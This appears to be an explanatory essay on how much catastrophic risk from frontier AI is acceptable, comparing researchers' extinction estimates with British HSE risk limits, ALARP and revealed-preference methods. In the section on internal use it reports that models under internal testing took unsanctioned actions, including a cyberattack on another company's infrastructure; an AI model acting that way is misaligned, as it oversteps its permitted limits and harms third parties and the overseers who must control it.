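# How much catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, and who decides

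## What does it mean to call a catastrophic risk acceptable?

An acceptable risk is a possible harm that a person, a company or a society agrees to live with, usually because avoiding it would be too expensive or mean giving up some benefit. Regulators of nuclear power stations, aircraft and chemical works have used the idea for decades. Some publish a yearly chance of death above which a plant may not run, and a much lower one below which inspectors stop pressing for improvements. Developers of frontier AI (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) and the governments that oversee them now have to decide how much risk to accept from a technology that some of its makers think could kill everyone.

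A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event or process that causes mass death or comparable damage, though the threshold varies between laws and studies. The worst case is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over humanity's future.

### Risk, and to whom

Much of the vocabulary comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety. In 1986 the chairman of a public inquiry into a planned reactor, Sizewell B, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk was tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which defines risk as both the chance of an adverse event and its consequences. In everyday speech, people often mean only one of these. In HSE's example, racegoers who call a high fence "risky" mostly mean that a fall there would be nasty,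 whether or not it is likely. A usable estimate needs a probability, a description of the event, a measure of how bad it would be and usually a time period, so "a ten per cent risk from AI" is incomplete because it gives only a probability.

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) extended its approach to nuclear risk to other industries, separates hazard from risk. A hazard is the potential for harm in a thing's own properties, such as the flammability of a stored liquid, and the risk is the chance that this potential does damage. In AI, a model's ability to explain how to make a toxin is closer to a hazard. The risk also depends on who wants the toxin, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared.

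Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills one particular person. It depends on who that person is. HSE points out that a national average for deaths by hang-gliding would be meaningless, since very few people hang-glide. Societal risk is the chance that a hazard kills many people in one event, and HSE judges it separately. A chemical works beside a housing estate may add very little to each resident's yearly risk and still be capable of killing fifty of them in one accident. If a hazard would kill everybody, each person's individual risk is at least as large as the chance of the event, so the two measures converge.

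Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are in place. Domestic gas, for example, would kill more people without boiler checks and other safety rules. With them, the yearly risk of death from gas in Great Britain in the late 1990s was 1 in 1,510,000, averaged over the whole population. If an AI developer trains its model to refuse questions about toxins and then adds filters, the residual risk includes the harm that might be done by users who get round both.

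### Tolerable and broadly acceptable

HSE distinguishes tolerable risks from broadly acceptable ones. A tolerable risk is one that people live with for the sake of a benefit, confident that it is being properly controlled and reduced further where possible. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that it needs no further action. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 British workers in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) were killed at work. That risk was tolerable because it was well below HSE's ceiling for workers of 1 in 1,000 a year, but it was high enough that employers had to keep working to reduce it. For members of the public on whom others impose a risk, the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE considers a risk broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year for workers and the public alike. It justifies this figure by comparing it with the background risk of dying, which is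 roughly 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime.

The risk from gas, 1 in 1,510,000, is below that line. HSE still continued its enforcement and publicity, because some landlords were skipping the safety checks and exposing their tenants to far more than the average risk. HSE's numbers are guidelines, and public concern can outweigh them. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licensing for commercial adventure activities, even though the historic death rate was low.

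A person who calls some risk of AI catastrophe "acceptable" may mean that it is negligible, or that it is serious but worth bearing. HSE calls the second kind of risk "tolerable" and requires that it be properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable, and reviewed periodically. A company that accepts a large risk for the sake of the benefits but does none of this is not tolerating the risk in HSE's sense. Calling a risk "tolerable" also doesn't imply that everyone exposed to it has agreed to bear it.

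### Estimate, compare, decide

An acceptance criterion is any rule, numerical or not, for deciding whether a risk may be taken. HSE uses one when it advises planners on new housing near chemical works. It calculates the yearly risk of death for a hypothetical resident and compares the result with two figures fixed beforehand. It advises planners to refuse permission if the risk is above 10 in a million, and raises no objection on safety grounds if it is below 1 in a million. If the risk falls between the two, HSE examines the case more closely, considering how many people would live there, how vulnerable they are, and how long each day they would be exposed.

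According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), it is standard practice in other industries for an organisation to estimate the risk, compare the estimate with its limit and, if the estimate is too high, add safety measures and estimate again. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to AI, where a developer that cannot bring the risk down far enough has to halt the release or recall the model. The developer compares the limit with the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, so it needs a new estimate each time it adds one.

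The timing of a risk limit matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to conclude that whatever risk it has measured is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues count protection against this motivated reasoning among the main arguments for setting a limit early.

A limit on acceptable risk can be set without a number. Some regulators ask whether the operator has used the best available technology, or whether the people affected have consented. Most frontier AI developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require specified safeguards, and don't state how likely harm is. They also tend to judge each danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, on its own. Ziosi and colleagues find that the developers' safety frameworks often omit a rule for combining these risks or leave it implicit. A model could therefore pass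 the test for each danger without anyone having examined its total risk.

### The decisions at stake

For frontier AI, the procedure would apply to a few decisions by a few companies. Koessler and colleagues name two of these decisions, whether to start a large training run and whether to deploy the resulting model. Using a model internally and publishing its weights should be treated separately.

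- **A large training run** brings into existence a model whose abilities nobody has yet measured. OpenAI told reporters in September 2026 that it had begun one on 28 August, for a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.
- **Internal use** means that staff test the model, or put it to work, before any customer sees it. Risk does not wait for the launch. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, recounts that models under internal testing at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took unsanctioned actions in the outside world, among them a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company.
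- **Release** through the company's own servers gives the public access while the developer keeps the power to monitor, restrict or withdraw the model.
- **Publication of the weights**, the learned numbers that make up a model, gives that power away. Anyone with a copy can run it and can try to strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Deciding to go ahead with an AI system means accepting some level of risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that deploys a system and so accepts a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. Even if the company never calculated that figure, it has accepted the risk, on behalf of many people who had no part in the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point against one developer, which it scored 4 per cent for setting a risk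 tolerance, the amount of risk a developer is prepared to bear. The developer's framework referred to an "acceptable" level of risk without defining it. The paper argues that the company would operate with some tolerance in any case, so it might as well state the one it was using.

Refusing to go ahead also means giving up benefits, and HSE says plainly that nobody's life has "nil risk". A limit of zero would forbid nearly everything, so the useful question is how far above zero to set it.

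### The probabilities that researchers give

This question drew attention beyond the specialist literature in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public post accusing the companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

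Other well-known people have given estimates similar to his. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, at 10 to 20 per cent for extinction, and Elon Musk at up to 20 per cent. Hinton's estimate covers the next 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*.

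Comparing these probabilities with a regulator's limit requires converting them into yearly risks. If a catastrophe has probability *P* over *T* years and the danger is the same every year, the yearly probability is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*). The danger would surely vary from year to year, so the results are only averages. Extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it.

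| Yearly chance that one person dies | Roughly |
|---|---|
| Using gas in Britain, late 1990s (HSE) | 1 in 1,510,000 |
| Boundary of the broadly acceptable (HSE) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ceiling for the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ceiling for workers (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent in 30 years, converted | 1 in 285 to 1 in 135 |
| Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend (HSE) | 1 in 100 |
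| Hubinger's 10 per cent in ten years, converted | 1 in 95 |

Taken at face value, Hubinger's estimate is about ten thousand times the one-in-a-million threshold that HSE and many other regulators use for risk to a single person, and about a hundred times the maximum risk that HSE would let an industry impose on the public. Even if his estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still equal that maximum. On HSE's scale, the risk of extinction would be broadly acceptable only if its probability over the next decade were below about 1 in 100,000.

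There are good reasons not to take the figures at face value. HSE's calculations for a nuclear plant start from recorded failure rates of valves, pumps and operators. No such records exist for an AI catastrophe, and Hubinger offered his number as a personal opinion. Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The figures also describe different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives 25 per cent to things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent gave 5 per cent to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. A later survey also arrived at 5 per cent, and the researchers who ran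 it warned, in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, that such predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth. Other researchers reject the numbers because they find the scenario far-fetched or doubt that any evidence could support a probability. Some people who reacted to Hubinger's post saw it as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

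The comparison is also weak because HSE's limits apply to a single activity or site, whereas Hubinger's 10 per cent covers the future of a whole industry. He calls the risk from existing models low, as Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports, but worries about later systems that could improve themselves. Any risk will therefore build up over many training runs and releases at several companies. Each run or release may look low-risk, and no company will face a single decision that carries the full 10 per cent.

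Even so, the gap is hard to dismiss, because it spans four orders of magnitude and some of the people who gave the high estimates are building the systems.

### How large it is, how large it may be, and who may say so

Arguments about these figures often conflate three questions. The first is how large the risk is, which calls for evidence and judgement about the world. The second is how large a risk is acceptable, which depends on what benefits are worth what dangers. The third is who has the authority to decide, and no one gains that authority by estimating the risk well or proposing a sensible limit.

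Coxon and Hubinger broadly agree about the danger but differ over what to do about it. One resigned, while the other wrote as a current employee who believes that his company is trying its best. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, writing in a personal capacity, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would get there first. The second reason has some merit, because if rivals would go ahead regardless, one company stopping might make nobody safer. But it sets no limit on how large the risk may be, since a sufficiently alarming rival can justify any risk.

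The questions overlap. Whoever estimates the risk has to decide which outcomes count as a catastrophe and whether to err on the side of caution, as HSE does by rule, and those choices reflect some view of what matters. This is a reason to make the choices openly, but it doesn't give an expert on neural networks the authority to decide how much danger other people should bear.

The older safety literature is fairly firm that experts alone should not decide what risk is acceptable. The Open University's teaching material says that scientists should measure risks and report the uncertainty, while society as a whole should settle what is tolerable, with no group privileged by right. HSE said in 1988 that the final judgement belongs to the people who have to bear the risk, not to experts alone, and that societies should reach it through public discussion, representative institutions and the law.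 Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to set limits for AI, but would have companies start experimenting with their own limits in the meantime.

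## Can acceptable risk be read off from what people already accept?

HSE held in 1988 that the people who bear a risk should have the final say on it. One way to estimate what they would say is to look at the dangers they already live with. Millions of people drive, ski, smoke and live near power stations, and governments record how many die. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to derive a general rule from those records. His approach became known as the method of revealed preferences, after the economists' practice of inferring what people want from what they do.

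### Starr's calculation

Starr expressed risk as deaths per person-hour of exposure. If a million people each spend 100 hours a year on a sport and 100 of them die doing it, the risk is 100 deaths in 100 million person-hours, or one per million. The hourly unit makes it possible to compare a two-hour flight with a lifetime spent next to a power line. As a reference point, Starr calculated the same rate for disease. A little under 1 American in 100 died of disease each year, and a year has 8,760 hours, so the rate was also roughly one death per million person-hours.

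Benefit was harder to measure. For voluntary activities, such as hunting, skiing, smoking and private flying, Starr used the average participant's annual spending. For involuntary exposures, such as living in a society that runs on electricity, he estimated how much the activity added to a person's annual income. He then plotted risk against benefit.

Two patterns came out of the plot. Accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much went with about eight times the risk. And for the same benefit, people put up with voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. (HSE's ceilings for workers and for the public, by comparison, differ by a factor of ten.)

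Starr meant engineers to use these results. He estimated that a conventional power station of a million kilowatts caused about four deaths a year, and because the public tolerated such stations, he treated that rate as one society had accepted. He argued that a nuclear station designed on purely economic grounds would be much safer. This method is attractive for a new technology because the record of older technologies sets the limit, so nobody has to argue about what it should be.

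The method depends on a large assumption, which Starr stated openly. He supposed that society has already found, by trial and error, close to the best balance between the risk and benefit of each established activity. There are many reasons to doubt this. The death rate from smoking in the 1960s reflected decades in which smokers did not know what cigarettes did to them. Some workers take dangerous jobs because they can find no others, and some families live beside a chemical works because the houses there are cheap. Death rates show what people put up with, which may be far from what they would have agreed to if they had known the danger and had an alternative.

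The numerical patterns were also fragile. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and found the results so sensitive to the assumptions and data handling that they doubted the simple formulas. For example, analysts must choose how much money to count as the "benefit" of hunting, and a cubic law magnifies any error in that figure.

AI poses a further difficulty, because people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. Societies learned about cars from a century of crashes, but the worst AI catastrophe would leave nobody alive to revise the limit on acceptable risk.

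### Asking people instead

A group of psychologists in Oregon proposed the more direct method of asking people. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated each item's total benefit to society, and others rated its total risk of death. Both groups gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky as the lowest got a 20.

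All the participants then judged whether the present risk of each item was acceptable. If they thought it too high, they wrote down how many times safer the activity would have to be, and if they thought it could be higher, how many times riskier. The instructions reminded them that safety has a price, and defined an acceptable level as one where further safety would not be worth its cost. Finally, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

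- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- how soon death would follow
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- how far a person can avoid harm by skill or care
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Half of the judgements were that the activity should be safer, 40 per cent that its risk was about right, and 10 per cent that the risk could be higher. If these people were at all typical, society had not struck the right balance, and Starr's records showed how much risk existed, not how much was acceptable. Current risk also bore little relation to benefit. But when the researchers divided each current risk by how many times safer participants wanted the activity to be, the resulting "acceptable" risks rose modestly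 with benefit (the correlations were 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups). The participants agreed with Starr that it is acceptable for a more useful activity to be more dangerous, but not that existing activities already followed this rule.

This conclusion rests on a narrow sample of 76 Oregonians, mostly liberal and environmentally minded, and a later study only partly supports it. In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) put the same questions about the same 30 items to 75 people across the United States, surveyed online in August 2013, after excluding eight who had not read the instructions. These respondents ranked the items in much the same order of risk as the Oregonians had 35 years earlier (a rank correlation of 0.83). But this time only 25.8 per cent of the judgements were "should be safer", 66.4 per cent were that the risk was acceptable, and acceptable risk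 was no longer associated with benefit.

Fox-Glassman and Weber think the change most likely happened because many of the activities had become safer. For example, the share of Americans who smoke fell from 34 per cent in 1978 to 19 per cent in 2011. If they are right, the change slightly supports Starr, since it suggests that society does correct its mistakes, but over decades. The other possibility is that the Oregon sample was more demanding. The ratings for individual items are a reason not to read too much into either study.

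| Item (2013 ratings) | Benefit | Risk | Times safer it would have to be | Dread, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 26 | 77 | 1.1 | 4.36 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 | 2.5 | 5.28 |
| Smoking | 13 | 56 | 1.0 | 2.69 |
| Motor vehicles | 60 | 50 | 7.9 | 2.56 |
| Pesticides | 32 | 31 | 0.7 | 3.67 |
| Skiing | 21 | 29 | 12.1 | 2.24 |

The fourth column comes from the 33 people who had rated risks, and a figure below 1 means they thought the item could be riskier. They wanted skiing to be twelve times safer but were content to leave handguns, which they considered the most dangerous item on the list, about as they were. It is hard to see a stable principle behind these two answers. Perhaps some respondents had given up on handgun control as impractical, were thinking about rights, or were tired, since the study took about 90 minutes. Numbers like these are not a sound basis for setting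 an industry's risk limit.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

A more durable finding is that ratings on the nine scales tend to move together, and two underlying factors account for most of the variation. Slovic described these in *Perception of Risk* (1987), using a longer list of hazards, and called them "dread risk" and "unknown risk". A hazard scores high on dread when people feel unable to control it, when it could kill many at once, when its effects are fatal, and when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. It scores high on unknown risk when it is new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. The higher a hazard scored for dread, the more people wanted regulators to restrict it. Experts, by contrast, mostly rated risk by expected deaths per year. League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it twentieth.

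The 2013 respondents still rated nuclear power highest on dread, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found that dread influenced perceived risk more than it had in 1978. Voluntariness and control also contributed more to the dread factor than before. The psychological work therefore supports Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk as one of several things people care about, but it does not support his factor of 1,000.

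Neither study's list included AI. An AI catastrophe of the kind Hubinger fears has nearly every feature of both factors: it is new, scientists understand it poorly, no individual can avoid it by being careful, it would kill many people at once, and the companies that stand to profit are a tiny part of the population at risk. Using a chatbot to draft a letter has hardly any of these features. The psychometric findings suggest that people would accept much less risk from such a catastrophe than from using a chatbot, so a survey that asks only about "AI" may get answers about either. A later section covers what people say when asked about AI risk.

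Slovic argued that lay people have a broader idea of risk than experts do, and that it includes legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether a danger is distributed fairly. This was his answer to the objection that dread is just an emotion and every death should count the same. His argument seems right about fairness and control, but it is less convincing about novelty, which fades with time whether or not the hazard has become safer.

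### The price of a small risk

Governments in the United States did not adopt Starr's curves, but they do use a narrower form of revealed preference, the value of a statistical life. This is the sum that people or agencies are willing to spend to prevent one expected death. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency, 100,000 people are each asked what they would pay to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. If they all got the reduction, one fewer of them would be expected to die. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10 million in total to prevent that one death. The agency stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

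The figures can also come from wages. If workers in one job face an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death and earn $1,420 a year more than similar workers elsewhere, they are in effect accepting $14.2 million per expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's method, which dates from 2013, relies on studies that compare wages in this way. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central estimate as $14.1 million.

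An agency uses the number to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $14.2 million per death prevented, a rule that costs $100 million a year passes if it prevents ten deaths a year, at $10 million each, but fails if it prevents only five, at $20 million each. The same arithmetic can illustrate HSE's limits. Removing a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is worth $1,420 a year to each person exposed, and removing a yearly risk of one in a million is worth $14.20. This gives some idea of why regulators lose interest at about one in a million.

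These estimates rest on a weaker assumption than Starr's. They require only that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are and have some choice about taking them, not that society as a whole has balanced every risk correctly. Even that often assumes too much. The average also doesn't settle whether some lives should count for more than others. In a Federal Register notice (2026), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its policy of valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, citing among others the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had written that he saw no sound rationale for the agency's approach. The figures also describe trades in tiny individual risks, and multiplying them up to the death of everybody is a different matter, which the section on extinction discusses.

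### What a year of life costs

If society had found the right balance, the last dollar spent on safety would buy about the same amount of life wherever it went. Otherwise, moving money from expensive measures to cheap ones would save more people for the same total spending. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 American measures, counting as a measure any change of behaviour or technology that lowers the chance of premature death in some group. They revised the estimates where they could, so that all of them gave the net cost per year of life saved.

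The results range from measures that save more money than they cost to some that cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median is $42,000. For medical measures it is $19,000, for injury reduction $48,000, and for the control of toxic substances $2.8 million, nearly 150 times the medical figure. Regulators also differ widely, with a median of $23,000 for measures from the Federal Aviation Administration and $7.6 million for those from the EPA. The transport department's present figure of $14.2 million per life comes to about $355,000 a year for someone with forty years left to live, an eighth of the median for toxin control. The gap would be wider after adjusting for inflation, since the study used 1993 dollars.

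Anyone who bases a limit for AI on existing practice has to choose which practice to use. They could cite the control of toxic chemicals to support a strict limit or hospitals to support a lax one, and either choice would reflect preferences that American society has revealed. In a 1996 follow-up study, Tengs and John Graham concluded that shifting money towards the cheaper measures could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year at no extra cost, which suggests that much of the variation is waste.

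The headline figures probably overstate the gap in what the country actually spends, for two reasons. First, the 1995 collection includes measures that were analysed but never carried out, and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman later pointed out that most of the environmental measures in the follow-up study had never taken effect. A rule that the government rejected as too expensive is no evidence of what it is willing to pay; if anything, it suggests that officials were watching the cost. Second, Tengs and colleagues discounted future years of life at 5 per cent a year, so a year of life saved three decades from now counts for less than a quarter of one saved today. Toxic substances often kill by causing cancer decades after exposure, so discounting makes controlling them look more expensive. Neither point is likely to remove a 150-fold gap altogether.

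### Mistakes or values?

Even a large remaining gap could reflect something other than error. A patient who has an operation agrees to its risks and gets its benefits, while someone who drinks from a contaminated well hasn't agreed to the risk, may not know about it, and bears it so that a factory owner can save money. People may reasonably want to spend more to prevent a death from the well than one from the operation, and toxic chemicals do badly on roughly the factors that Slovic identified (dread, lack of control, unfairness). On this view, a uniform cost per life-year would be a mistake because it would ignore consent and fairness.

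This reply has force, but with enough factors to choose from, one can explain any pattern of spending after the fact as an expression of values. The test is whether people say they want the differences when asked, and the evidence on that is mixed. The 2013 respondents rated pesticides as involuntary, delayed and poorly understood by those exposed. Yet they thought the risk from pesticides was about acceptable or could be somewhat higher, and they wanted cars, which they did not particularly dread, to be five to eight times safer. The sample is small and the answers are noisy, as the skiing figure shows, but they give little support to the idea that heavy spending on toxins simply reflects what the public wants.

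The balance also changes with the government. In 2020 the EPA decided that it was not "appropriate and necessary" to regulate toxic emissions from coal- and oil-fired power plants, after weighing the costs mainly against the benefits of cutting the targeted pollutants. In 2023 and 2024 it counted broader health gains, reversed that decision and tightened the standards. National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) recounts that the EPA then repealed the 2024 changes, using an analysis that put a dollar figure on the savings to industry but not on the health benefits. States and health organisations challenged the repeal in court in March 2026.

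The repeal followed a wider change. On 12 January 2026, the EPA issued a rule on gas turbines and stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The EPA argued that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. A spokesperson said in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) that not pricing health effects doesn't mean ignoring them, and the agency said it would price them again once its models were good enough. Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), an openly hostile account, argues that the agency's established methods already allowed for the uncertainty, and that later rules left out the lives saved altogether.

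Whoever is right about the science, a cost-benefit analysis that puts a monetary value on costs but not on benefits will tend to favour the cheaper option. The same could happen with AI, where estimates of harm are far less certain than those for air pollution and estimates of revenue are comparatively firm. Someone using revealed preferences to judge how much mercury Americans accept from power stations would have reached three different conclusions in 2020, 2024 and 2026.

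### Options, not risks

Fischhoff, Slovic and three co-authors went further in their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981). They argued that the question "how much risk is acceptable?" has no general answer, because people accept options rather than risks, and each option brings some risk along with its costs and benefits. The acceptable risk is then the risk of the best option, and it changes with the available options, the information and the values of the person choosing.

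A hypothetical AI developer has finished a model. Releasing it to everyone carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and the only alternative under discussion is to shelve it. Someone who thinks the benefits are very large may choose release, and an observer following Starr would conclude that a 1 in 1,000 risk is acceptable. If the developer could also supply the model only to vetted customers, with most of the benefit and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the same person, with the same values, would presumably choose that instead. The 1 in 1,000 risk would then no longer be acceptable, because a better option had become available.

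Past choices are a poor guide to acceptable risk largely because they depend on the options people had. Drivers in the 1960s accepted cars without airbags because nobody was selling cars with them. Whoever decides which options are considered therefore has a good deal of power over which risks seem acceptable. When AI companies argue that less careful rivals would otherwise build the technology first, they leave out the option of everyone developing it more slowly.

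But the argument can also be used against caution. If every decision is a fresh comparison, a company that has already built its model can always describe the alternatives so that release looks best. Koessler and colleagues want early limits to prevent this kind of motivated reasoning. Fischhoff and his co-authors are right that no single number follows from the facts about what people tolerate, but a society can still choose one as a ceiling to hold its decision-makers to, and compare options below it, roughly as HSE does.

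## When is a risk low enough to stop reducing it?

HSE sets a ceiling for a risk and a floor, the level that it considers broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE calls this rule ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

### The three bands

An operator first estimates the yearly chance that its plant kills one particular person. HSE has operators use a hypothetical person, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest the site, so that a low average cannot hide a high risk to a neighbour. If the result is above the ceiling, the operator must change the plant or stop, however useful the plant is, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it going. If the result is below the ceiling, the operator lists further safety measures, works out what each would cost and how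 much risk it would remove, and adopts every one that passes the ALARP test. Below the floor, HSE seldom asks for more, though the operator still has a legal duty to take any reasonably practicable precaution. The operator must also repeat this process from time to time, because a better technique may have appeared.

HSE chose this mixture because simpler rules fail on their own. A fixed limit protects every individual, but regulators who rely on it alone tend to assume the worst case and may impose large costs to remove small risks. Cost-benefit analysis avoids that, but it sets no limit on the risk to any one person. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology ignores cost, and would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

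The boundary figures are based on a cautious use of revealed preferences. In the 1992 revision of its nuclear document, HSE set the ceiling for workers at 1 in 1,000 a year because that was about the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced more. A worker exposed to the maximum risk for forty years would have about a 4 per cent chance of dying from it. Michael Barnes, who had conducted the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, suggested a stricter figure of 1 in 5,000 as the average for a plant's workforce. HSE declined to make this the limit because an operator could lower the average by counting staff who never go near the radiation.

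For the public, HSE judged that the ceiling should be at least ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000 a year. It noted that this happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, but it chose the factor of ten by judgement, not calculation. Barnes wanted 1 in 100,000. HSE kept its general ceiling and adopted his figure as a benchmark only for new nuclear stations, because a new station could meet it. A regulator can therefore reasonably set a stricter limit for a new technology than for an old one, since the designers can still build the safety in.

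The floor of 1 in a million a year is about the same as the risk of electrocution at home and a hundredth of the risk of dying on the roads. HSE set it there because a risk of this size doesn't worry people or change how they behave, provided they get some benefit and someone maintains the precautions.

HSE concedes that its risk ceilings "rarely bite" because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries keep risk well below them. In practice, the ALARP test usually determines when an operator may stop reducing risk.

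### Risks too small to regulate

American regulators similarly disregard risks below a "de minimis" level, usually one in a million over a lifetime. Spread over seventy years, that is about 1 in 70 million a year, some seventy times stricter than the British figure of one in a million a year. The Food and Drug Administration applies the de minimis level to residues of cancer-causing animal drugs in meat. For toxic air pollutants, the EPA tries to keep as many people as possible below a lifetime risk of one in a million, and presumes that up to 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for the person most exposed. The 1 in 10,000 limit is about 1 in 700,000 a year, close to HSE's floor.

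According to The Open University, a one-in-a-million estimate of this sort is an upper bound, so the true risk is probably lower and may be zero. AI researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk are mostly personal best guesses, so the true risk could as easily be higher as lower. A developer that compared its best guess with a de minimis level would be using a test designed for deliberately pessimistic estimates.

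Whether officials may ignore a trivial risk depends on the statute. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court considered two cosmetic dyes that cause cancer in animals. The government put the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 9 million for one dye and 1 in 19 billion for the other. The court still held that the government could not approve them, because Congress had banned cancer-causing colour additives with no exception for tiny risks.

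The main objection to any such level is that small risks add up. Someone exposed to a thousand risks of 1 in a million a year bears a total risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is HSE's ceiling for workers. A single risk of 1 in a million a year, imposed on all 330 million Americans, kills about 330 of them annually. HSE answers that many activities that create such risks also reduce other dangers. Electricity kills some people every year, but it saves many more by lighting homes and running life-support machines.

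That answer works for electricity, where the people at risk also benefit, but not for every small risk that someone might want to impose. If a frontier developer issued fifty models and updates in a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly chance would be 1 in 20,000, even though each release passed as negligible. Regulators can address this by applying the limit to the total risk, as HSE does when it sets its ceiling for a whole plant and not for each valve.

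### Gross disproportion

The ALARP test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether the Board could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road in a mine. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner is excused only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever creates the risk. Bampton (2025) points out in a talk on the case that the owner must do this weighing before any accident, so a company cannot defend itself with a calculation it first made afterwards.

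In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure that costs £2 million and prevents £1 million of harm fails. Under ALARP it may be compulsory, because a cost of twice the benefit is not necessarily grossly disproportionate. The ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate is called the disproportion factor, and the courts have never fixed it. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors started from the evidence it gave to the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987, which allowed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. According to slides from a meeting of British pipeline operators, UKOPA (2006), the factor rarely goes above about 30. HSE offers no formula, but holds that the factor should rise with the risk, partly because mistakes in the estimate lead to more deaths when the risk is high.

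HSE's guidance to inspectors dates from 2001, and HSE now describes the original guidelines as historical. But the framework is still current in the nuclear industry, where the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) makes tolerability of risk central to its decisions.

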